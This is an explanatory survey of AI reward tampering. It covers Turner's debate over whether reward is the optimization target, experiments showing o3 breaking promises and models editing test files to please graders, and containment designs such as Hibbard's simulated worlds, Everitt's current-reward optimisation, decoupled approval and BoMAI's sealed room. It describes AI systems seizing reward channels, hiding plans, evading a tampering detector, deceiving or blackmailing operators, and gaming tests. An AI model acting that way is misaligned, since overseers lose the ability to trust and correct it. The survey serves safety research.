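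The argument seems sound for the idealised agent it describes. The step to catastrophe depends mostly on the last two assumptions, that lasting control is possible and that the agent would win a contest for it, and no calculation about rewards can establish them. The earlier step, from an ambiguous reward to a test of the ambiguity, assumes much less. It still requires an agent that plans to maximise reward, and not everyone accepts that training produces one.

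### Whether training makes reward the goal

The best-known objection comes from Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that reward has a mechanical job in training, which is to change the network that chooses the actions. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world. In their simplest form, they make this change after each action:

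$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward that followed. If $G_t$ is positive, the update makes the action just taken more likely in similar situations. The formula does not require the network to represent reward, and actions the agent has never tried do not appear in it.

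Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was active in the network at the time, which probably had to do with rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns about the button and what it does. It could press the button itself, but its decisions still come from the habits about rubbish that training has built. Pressing the button would also turn it into a robot that cares about buttons, which would leave more rubbish on the floor. Turner therefore expects the robot not to press the button.

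Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it equally favours agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people do not make that their aim.

Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods reach the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything. In the real world, an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because AIXI is defined as a reward maximiser, but doubts that training produces anything like it.

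This objection barely applies to the simpler agents. A Q-learning agent that wanders at random around the garden will eventually step on the bucket, and the points will raise its estimate for that square whether or not it has any concept of reward. Turner's point applies to rule changes that an agent would have to think of before trying, such as writing to the memory that stores its world. The same parameters $\theta$ govern all of the robot's behaviour, so training it on the rubbish task also affects what it does about the button, but there is disagreement about the direction of that effect.

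### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments under Turner's essay that if an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden added that this is most likely when reward and task always differ slightly. For instance, an AI trained on human ratings can nearly always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like. In Turner's rubbish example, reward and task coincide exactly, so the agent gains nothing by thinking about the button.

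Gwern, whose program reproduced Armstrong's blocks, has also disagreed. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Gwern argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen treated Turner's robot as a case where one of the six assumptions fails, because the robot is so strongly biased towards "reward comes from binning rubbish" that it never considers the alternative. He accepted that narrow training may produce agents like this, but doubted that they could handle new tasks. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with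 the physical source of that observation. The same would be true of an assistant that treats hearing "perfect, that's great" from its user as the sign of success.

Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor guide. It works slowly and only through lives that people have actually lived, so it has not yet adapted human aims to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined circumstances and correct it before those circumstances arise.

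In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) restated the case with the example of a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish for doing tricks. Once grown, the bear discovers that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, so it no longer needs to do the tricks. A general-purpose AI could likewise tamper with the computer that stores its rewards. Bengio and colleagues argue that the best policy for long-run reward is then to take over the reward mechanism and guard it. An AI planning this would also have reason to hide its plan until it could succeed.

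They concede that an AI would probably have no chance to tamper during training, while people were watching, so it would have to infer later that tampering would work. They call tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes maximising reward seriously. Turner could accept all of this and still deny that trained agents take maximising reward seriously. The claim about the best policy also rests on the 2022 paper that Cohen co-wrote, so it is not independent support.

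Today's language models differ from the agent either side first had in mind. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model would matter in ways the essay had not analysed. A robot that learns only from rubbish and bins has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, whereas a language model has already learned about reward, graders and reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what the grader will reward and then scores well, the update can strengthen that reasoning.

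### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model is pursuing its task or its reward, because the two usually call for the same actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents. One copy was trained on documents in which OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, but the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task at any cost. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. A model that follows its developers should then behave differently from one that follows its grader.

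The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test. They also had to include two authorities with conflicting preferences, because in early trials with only one, models assumed that others shared its preference. A model that learned what a grader liked might then adopt that preference because it believed users shared it.

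The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its coding task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

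The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents. Telling it that graders reward finishing by any means barely changed that rate, so it may already have been acting on something like that belief.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not become more obedient in general. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing test files. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which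 suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article, describes a simpler case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Evidence from inside other models supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward in training, so the representation was evidently contributing to its score.

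These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to how its reward is produced. However, the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from only one run of one model family. Most of the tests with invented documents used short programming tasks, and training on those documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification.

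They also don't show a model that meets Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", which reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The o3 version that broke its promise did so to finish its assignment. Following a grader's preferences is also very different from taking control of the grader. In Anthropic's experiment on editing reward code, a model that researchers had trained to be dishonest edited that code in only about one in 730 trials. That rate supports Turner's view, since an agent that cared mainly about reward would have been unlikely to pass up so many chances.

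### Which reward, and for how long

"Reward" can refer to several quantities that are normally equal, and an agent could pursue any of them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI that wants a high number in the log files. Training reinforces its behavior when it gets that number by passing tests, but not when it edits the log without affecting the reward that the training algorithm uses. In Cohen's camera example, a display, a camera, a wire and a memory cell likewise all carry the same number until somebody interferes with one of them. Ordinary training directly reinforces only the forms of tampering that change the number the learning algorithm reads.

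Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that works in every training environment. The same reasoning applies to similar motivations, such as an AI wanting developers to keep and deploy it even if that means getting less reward. The article considers it far from certain that any of these motivations will arise. Redwood's later article, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to this pattern.

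*Fitness-Seekers* also proposes an experiment that comes close to Turner's definition. Developers would give an AI real control over its own training in an isolated container, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cared only about its current reward should take the offer, even if it expected never to be deployed afterwards. But the AI may not believe the developers. If it took the offer and they then trained it to refuse, it might learn only to distrust such offers.

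Even an AI known to seek reward might not try to take permanent control of it. According to Redwood Research, this depends largely on how long the AI thinks its current episode is, where an episode is the set of actions that share a reward. An AI that is rewarded after building one piece of software has little time to overpower anyone before then. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, it has far more time to act and more reward to gain by succeeding.

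## Giving the agent goals that concern only its own world

An agent has reason to interfere with its reward channel if it wants the number that channel produces. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a plain reward maximiser will rewire the channel if it can and if doing so yields more than any genuine reward. Designers could instead give the agent a goal about the contents of its constructed world, such as the number of wet plants in the tomato garden. The agent might still be able to reach the simulator's memory or the operators, but it would have much less reason to do so.

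### A utility function over the simulated world

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed this for testing AI designs that may be more intelligent than people. A learning program first builds a statistical model of the real world by watching people. The program has to see how the world responds to actions, but Hibbard considers it too dangerous to let it act. Instead, many separate AI systems, none more capable than a human, talk to people while the program observes. The finished model then serves as the tested agent's simulated world.

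The agent's utility function, which rates how good each possible history is, takes only histories of the simulated world as input. It ignores anything after the simulation's end date. The designers run the simulation many times and then explore the recorded futures on a zoomable map, much as meteorologists compare weather forecasts. These futures show what sort of world the agent would try to bring about, though Hibbard doesn't expect them to be accurate predictions.

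The agent may well work out that it is in a test, because its world is modelled on one where people build such tests. Hibbard argues that this would not give it a motive to escape. A person trapped in a simulation would want to get out because what people care about is in the real world. If everything the agent cares about is in the simulation, it has no more motive to leave than people have to move into one. For the same reason, it would not behave well merely to win its release.

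The real world could still be useful to the agent, because people there can edit the simulation. The agent might offer to work for them in the real world if they changed its world to its liking, and write the offer somewhere in the simulation where they would read it. Hibbard therefore requires every run to finish before anyone looks at it, so an agent that understands the test knows that its offer would arrive too late. This rule doesn't deal with testers who want to use the agent for their own purposes even without a bribe. Hibbard compares them to the people who handle nuclear weapons, and recommends publishing the test results.

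The tomato garden shows why the bribe is a problem even for an agent that cares only about wet plants. If operators restart the garden when the agent waits in a corner, as in the earlier example, the simulated plants actually become wet, so the agent would still have reason to wait there. Hibbard's rule would also prevent this, because nobody could restart a world they weren't watching.

A released version of the agent would need a utility function about the real world, so it would lack the feature that made the test safe. The test can still show how a design treats people, since the simulation includes models of them.

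### A world that exists only as mathematics

A 2018 variant also removes the operators from the agent's goal. The garden's starting state and rules define a mathematical object, just as the rules of chess determine which positions are possible whether or not anyone owns a board. The agent's goal concerns that object, while the operators compute a copy of it and watch. If the agent seized more computers or bribed an operator, it would change the copy but not the object, because the garden's rules include no operators or computers.

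The table compares this goal with the others. It shows which acts would help an agent that otherwise stood idle in the garden.

| Act | Agent wants reward to arrive | Agent wants wet plants in the running simulation | Agent wants wet plants in the mathematical garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bucket on its head | Helps | No help | No help |
| Step off the board and overwrite the count | Helps | No help | No help |
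| Wait in the corner for a restart | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Turn a valve that slows the drying | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Such an agent could do engineering. People would build a world whose materials behave like real ones, let the agent design a bridge there, and then build the bridge in reality. If the bridge failed, they would look for the difference in physics that caused the failure, correct the constructed world and try again. The agent could not help with problems that require reasoning about the real world, such as how to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

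The evolved circuit that became a radio receiver inspired part of this proposal. If the algorithm had scored designs in a computer model without the laboratory's stray signals, an aerial would not have improved a design's score.

One objection is that even if more computers can't change the mathematical garden, they might help the agent find a better plan for it. The defence is that the agent is a mathematical object too, running on idealised hardware of a fixed size, with no spare computers to seize. This is consistent, but it requires an agent that wants only the result of running its own program, unmodified, on the hardware it was given, and it is hard to see how to build one.

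A more serious objection is that the agent might come to model the computer that runs its world. A capable agent would probably look for simplified models that predict the world well, because exact calculation takes too long. One candidate model contains both the garden and the computer. This model is false of the mathematical garden, but an experiment would seem to confirm it. If the agent stepped off the edge of the board and the count jumped because the garden was running on a real machine, only the larger model would have predicted the jump.

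For an agent that favours simple hypotheses, safety then depends on which model is shorter to describe. A small board with ten tomato plants takes far fewer bits to describe than the same board plus a computer and a planet. But if the constructed world is a detailed copy of the real one, the order might be reversed, because it could be shorter to state the laws of the real world and add that somebody there made a copy. Unfortunately, a detailed copy would also be the most useful kind of world for engineering.

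Designers could write the world's rules into the agent by hand and let it consider no others. Chess programs work this way, so their search never includes rewriting the computer's memory. Critics reply that intelligence gets its power from searching through hypotheses, and that planning from fixed rules would be far too slow in a rich world. Fixed rules can be enough for superhuman play in a small world like chess, but a workshop full of materials is a far larger world.

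Real hardware also lets influence leak between the constructed world and the outside. In a row-hammer attack, for example, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. Influence that leaks out would not matter much if the agent had no reason to use it. Leaks inward are worse, because the running copy of the world then stops following the rules that define the agent's goal. Error correction can make hardware errors rarer, but it would not fix a mistake in the simulator's code.

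### Whether the designs would work outside

An agent in a constructed world might not produce designs that work in the real one. Human engineers work within many constraints that they would struggle to put into words, and a design can satisfy every written rule while breaking several unwritten ones. Defenders of the approach answer that people can already write down all the physics that many engineering tasks need. Building designs, seeing how they fail and correcting them would catch some of the remaining errors, provided the failures were small.

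Some failures would be large. Suppose the agent designs a factory controlled by another AI, and this controller works out for itself what sort of world it is in. It runs the factory sensibly in the constructed world, where it finds only machines, but in a real factory it finds people it could manipulate and computers it could break into.

Designers could forbid designs that contain agents, but they would need a reliable way to recognise an agent. They could also require every agent in a design to care only about the constructed world, but they would need a definition of that restriction precise enough for an engineer to use. With one, people could even use such an AI to design a more capable successor with the same restriction. Sceptics found this requirement unhelpful without a method for meeting it, since one might as well ask for an AI that is already friendly. The proposal's defenders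 concede that the restriction could be about as hard to build as a general-purpose AI with the right goals.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to study a related remedy for reinforcement learning. These diagrams show events, the agent's choices and its rewards, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to tamper with something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward. Chains that reach the reward only through the agent's own later actions don't count, because they give it a reason to gather information, not to tamper.

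The running example is a board on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. Two squares hold the signs in this formula, plus for diamonds and minus for rocks, and the agent flips a sign by walking onto its square.

The diagram starts with a square for the agent's current action. One arrow runs from it to a circle for the next arrangement of the board, and another to a circle for the next reward function. An arrow leads from each circle to the next reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward through its effect on the board, but the path through the reward function gives it an incentive to tamper with that function.

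Everitt and colleagues remove that path by changing what the agent maximises. Let $S_k$ be the arrangement of the board at step $k$ and $\Theta_k$ the setting of the signs at that step. At time $t$, an ordinary agent and the modified agent choose their actions to maximise

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta_k)}_{\text{ordinary}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta_t)}_{\text{modified}}$$

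where $m$ is the last step. The modified agent judges every future arrangement by its present reward function, a method called current-reward-function optimisation. Suppose one diamond and two rocks are within reach. Bringing only the diamond earns 1 point per step. An ordinary agent can do better by flipping the minus sign and bringing all three objects, for 3 points. The modified agent gives that future a score of $1 - 2 = -1$, so it leaves the sign alone.

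*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2016 paper by Everitt and three others, which concluded that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges futures by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for agents that can rewrite their own code.

The method works only if the agent can apply the present reward function to situations it imagines. Planning with a model of the world isn't enough, because many agents also learn a model of their reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent steps on the rock square by accident a few times, it may learn that flipping the sign increases reward, and it will then plan to flip it.

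Designers must also decide what the agent assumes about its own later behaviour. If it foresees that a changed reward function would change its later actions, it will protect the present function from everyone, including the designers. If it plans as though the present function will always guide it, it won't resist correction, but it won't protect the function either, so it would walk across the sign squares if that were the shortest route. It might also start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even if it could predict that the user will want no more than a million diamonds.

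### When the inputs are false

In another version of the board, the reward function's input is a view of only the agent's square and the eight around it. The agent can visit a special square to stick a picture of a diamond over part of this view. Its best plan is to memorise the way to the goal area, cover the view with fake diamonds and walk there. Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't prevent this, because the function is intact and correctly scores the input it receives.

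Everitt and colleagues recommend applying the reward function to what the agent believes about the board, an idea Hibbard proposed in 2012. An agent that remembers covering its camera with pictures doesn't believe that the goal area is full of diamonds. It also gains nothing by planning to deceive itself, because it judges the plan by what it believes now.

When people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent can tamper in a third way, by choosing who gives the feedback. It can visit a fool who approves of everything instead of an expert who says truthfully what the user wants. Each remedy depends on a different assumption.

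| What the agent changes | Remedy | What the designers must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Judge the future by the present function | Let the agent apply that function to imagined situations |
| The function's inputs | Judge the situations the agent believes in | Find the right beliefs inside the agent |
| The feedback that trains the function | Have the agent infer what the user wants, allowing for bad feedback | Specify how likely each kind of feedback is, including feedback from the fool |

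The assumption in the first row is often realistic, because the designers usually wrote the reward program. The assumption in the second row is much harder to meet when the agent learns its own model of the world. That model may be unreadable, may change as the agent learns, and may not clearly separate beliefs about diamonds from beliefs about pictures of diamonds.

### Learning from feedback the agent can corrupt

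These remedies are for agents that plan. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for a way to train neural networks when the agent can influence all the feedback. They used REALab, the simulator in which the distance between two blocks stores the reward. The agent was supposed to collect apples, but the ordinary learner that Kumar and colleagues describe ignored the apples and carried the blocks around.

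In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks a supervisor about the other, and only the supervisor's answer changes the policy. Suppose that grabbing a block adds 100 to whatever answer arrives. In ordinary learning, the extra 100 strengthens the habit of grabbing. With decoupling, it goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so on average it favours no action. If $k$ is the action in the question, $\delta(s,k)$ the honest answer and $c$ the corruption, the expected update is

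$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

because $c$ does not depend on $k$ and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
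| Approval of the action it performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from tampering, so 6% is probably about how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. The detector worked well on agents that had not trained against it, but an agent that had done so moved each block a little at a time and often escaped detection.

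Most of the improvement came from using approval, which makes the agent consider one step at a time. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer, so it doesn't cover a trick that raises only the answers about tampering. The supervisor in the experiment was a network trained on the true rewards, which would rarely be available in practice.

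In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simpler separation on two small language models that graded their own work. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the true quality stayed near 0.05. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the models still overrated their summaries, but by about 0.55 instead of 0.92. Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

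Indifference methods adjust an agent's reward so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event. In the main example of *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), a robot is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at a concert, but it later earns reward by selling drinks to anyone wearing one, so it gives everyone a wristband. Designers can fix this by basing the drinks reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Another method gives the agent the same fixed reward whenever some event happens, which makes it plan as though the event were impossible. Designers might want to use this to make an agent plan as though nobody outside could edit the simulation, but the method works only if the agent can't affect the event's probability, and an agent that can bribe its operators can change how likely an edit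 is. A third method compensates the agent when designers replace its reward function. The agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation rule, so its goal gives it no reason to preserve the rule.

### Whether training can produce such a goal

Hibbard's agent and the modified agent on the board both plan using an explicit goal that engineers wrote down. But whatever goals language models have are spread across their parameters, with no separate reward function that they consult before acting. Developers can only influence those goals through training, and the training algorithm reads a number from memory. As in the example of the box and the camera, it's impossible to tell from that number alone whether it stands for wet plants or for itself.

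A correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and for nothing else. The coin was usually at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there rather than to the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find training situations in which the intended goal and its rival lead to different behaviour, so that the reward can favour the intended one. For the video game, that could mean moving the coin. The method assumes that the reward is reliable in those situations. This is difficult to ensure in a constructed world, because the rival goal concerns the reward record itself. To teach the agent to care about the plants rather than the count in memory, designers would need episodes in which the count is wrong but the reward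 is right. They could take the reward from a second, protected count, but the agent might then learn to care about that count instead. If they kept changing where and how they stored the count, keeping the plants wet might become the simplest goal that fits every episode. This approach seems worth trying, though it isn't guaranteed to work.

It would also be hard to check whether the training had worked. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof of strict limits on what observers can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour. The limits come from differences between the agent's model of the world and its real surroundings, and from situations unlike those in which people observed it. The study therefore examines the internal activity of a language model navigating a simulated space, and extracts its picture of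 the surroundings and its plans. Designers would need a tool of this kind to tell whether a plan refers to plants in the constructed world or to the computer memory that represents them, which is a much harder problem than reading a route from a model's internal activity.

The evidence on current training is not encouraging. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, training directly on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but scores on a hidden safety measure did not improve and sometimes fell. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may change only what a model believes the grader rewards.

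They also distinguish reward-seeking from "metagaming", in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside its scenario. A metagaming model might fully understand its grader and still act on other values. Hibbard's proposal needs an agent like this, which can know about the outer world without caring about it. Redwood Research raises the possibility of an AI that mainly wants its developers to deploy it. Its goal would concern the outer world from the start, however carefully the designers had defined reward inside the constructed one.

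Developers can tell a language model to care only about the simulated office and its files. The model may not comply, just as Claude Opus 4.1 often edited test files despite instructions to leave them alone.

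## Shortening the horizon and sealing the room

Developers do not yet have enough control over what an agent learns to care about to give it a goal confined to its constructed world. Another design lets the agent seek reward and accepts that it will work out that an outer world exists. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They tried to ensure that nothing the agent did to the outer world could affect any reward it was trying to maximize.

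### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a text in reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the agent chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. The operator's role is to judge work that no program could score, such as a research proposal, not to act as a safeguard.

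The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens. The agent gets zero reward and an empty text for every remaining step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator has been giving 0.6 per step. An agent that persuades the operator to leave after step 40 loses 36 points, and nothing the operator does outside can restore them. The next episode starts when an operator is inside and the door has locked again.

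Cohen and colleagues sketch a room they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by two concrete boxes with a near-vacuum inside each, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises while the door is shut, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside.

They describe the arrangement with a causal diagram like the ones Everitt and colleagues used for tampering. Arrows run from each action to the state of the room, and from the room to the next text and reward. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, so an action can return from outside only by this route:

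action in episode 1 → room → outside world → room in episode 2 → reward in episode 2

When the agent chooses the action, it doesn't count the reward at the end of this chain. No other chain leads out of the room and back to a reward, so the agent gains nothing from power in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious". In the earlier example, a short horizon discouraged tampering because the attempt used up too many steps, whereas here the horizon ends before the agent can affect anything outside.

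### Learning with a human mentor

The agent starts with a vast set of world models, each a program that takes in actions and puts out texts and rewards. It gives every model a starting weight and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as replies arrive. At the start of an episode it picks the single most probable model, $\hat\nu$, and plans the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_j\right]$$

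where $m$ is the number of steps and $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ of this episode. The agent is myopic only in that the sum stops at the end of the episode.

To learn, the agent also needs to see the results of actions it would not have chosen. BoMAI doesn't experiment by itself. It hands whole episodes to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, and learns from what follows. The probability of a mentor episode is

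$$\min\{1,\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and the gain measures how much the agent expects to learn about the world and about the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls towards zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better.

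Cohen presented the design in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and paid small prizes for good criticism. When asked there why a human should do the exploring, he answered that a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a cheat code.

### Rewards in a computer's memory

The causal diagram describes the real room, but the agent plans with its own model of the room, which may be wrong. The episode's rewards are fixed by the time the door opens, but only as numbers stored in silicon, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call "a famously mutable substrate" in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*.

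As with the box and the camera, ordinary rewards can't show the agent which of two world models is right. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, the memory model, it is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. An agent using the memory model would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the stored number.

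Since evidence from good behaviour can't remove the memory model, Cohen and colleagues lower its starting weight. Each of their world models runs in two phases. During an episode, it has only $\ell$ cells of working memory and must output that episode's texts and rewards. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. Each model's starting weight includes the factor $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1.

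A model in which the outside world doesn't change during an episode needs only enough cells to describe the room, and can compute outside events afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards has to compute those events before it outputs the rewards, which uses more of the penalized memory. If this takes 20 extra cells, the penalty divides the model's weight by about a million when $\beta = 1/2$, and by $10^{20}$ when $\beta = 1/10$. The agent plans with only the most probable model, so a model that remains less probable than another has no effect on its plans.

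### The theorem and its assumptions

A world model is "benign" if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that this episode's actions can't influence by way of the outside world. The main safety result is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr\big[\text{from some episode onwards, } \hat\nu \text{ is always benign}\big] = 1$$

Designers can therefore bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by making $\beta$ small enough. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's candidate models and that the mentor's true policy is among its candidate policies. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. Under these assumptions, the agent's leading model eventually predicts the results of the agent's own behaviour accurately and, with a small $\beta$, very probably uses no more memory than the true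 model. By the memory assumption, any model that meets both conditions must be benign.

The assumption about memory is plausible, since simulating a room and a planet should take more memory than simulating the room alone, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten standard test environments for reinforcement learning and found that successful agents tended to have larger neural networks in larger environments. The widest layer had 20 units for an environment with two dimensions, and 400 and 1,600 for two environments with 24. However, these networks mostly chose actions, and none of the environments contained another, as the world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only to show that the assumption is testable.

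Nobody knows how small $\beta$ would have to be. With a smaller $\beta$, the agent would also need more evidence before it could predict well, because the penalty favours crude models that use less memory than the true one.

### Before the limit

The theorem guarantees good behaviour from some episode onwards but does not specify which one. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the dangerous period should be short or absent, because the mentor can easily teach the agent that reward stops when the door opens, and the agent should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This argument seems reasonable for an agent that knows only its room, but it would not apply to a language model, which has read about the outside world before its first episode.

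In the forum discussion, Paul Christiano argued that a theorem about the agent's behaviour in the limit might not need the memory device. Each time the agent acted on a false belief about tampering, its prediction would fail and the false model would lose weight, so this could happen only finitely many times. But an agent that learned this way might do serious harm first. Cohen replied that he wanted the proof to work without any dangerous behaviour, with the bad models losing out before the agent tested them. Christiano accepted the aim but doubted that the design met it, because things other than memory could mislead the agent in the same way.

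An earlier version penalised computing time instead of memory. Christiano showed that this penalty would have no effect until after an unimaginably large number of episodes. Cohen conceded the point, and by 2020 he and his co-authors had replaced the penalty.

BoMAI is also impossible to run. Its candidate models include simulations of the entire world, and it plans by comparing every possible sequence of actions. With only two choices per step, a 100-step episode has more than $10^{30}$ sequences. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the exhaustive method for playing board games that preceded practical programs such as AlphaZero. BoMAI could likewise lead to useful programs, but an approximation would need its own safety proof, because the theorem depends on the exact weights.

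### What the operator carries out

The agent can still seek reward by influencing the person in the room. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who won several of Cohen's prizes, thought it more than 90% likely that, with long enough episodes and answers, the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnosis or persuading the operator of a world view that favoured generosity to the AI. In his simpler example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. An agent seeking reward should answer no even when the truth is yes, because a yes would make the operator leave the room. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks the operator can reward without leaving.

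For the same reason, the agent produces answers that look good but may not be. Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal, so the operators become better judges. Dai objected that each counterargument would also be optimised to persuade, so the operators might have to search an exponentially large tree of arguments.

An answer could also do harm after the room opens. Dai worried that it might contain persuasive but false ideas that the operator would want to spread. Cohen replied that the agent would have no incentive to make its ideas spread, so a catastrophe would have to be an accident, and accidents that large are unlikely without an incentive behind them. He proposed adding a second operator who watches the first for signs of manipulation and can only end the episode. Dai answered that repeatedly patching the design and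 trying again makes it more likely that people will eventually encounter a catastrophic form of persuasion. The disagreement led Cohen to replace "benign", his original term for the agent, with Dai's suggestion, "unambitious", because the proof covers the agent's incentives and not the effects of its answers.

The agent could also try blackmail by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it full reward. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this very dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

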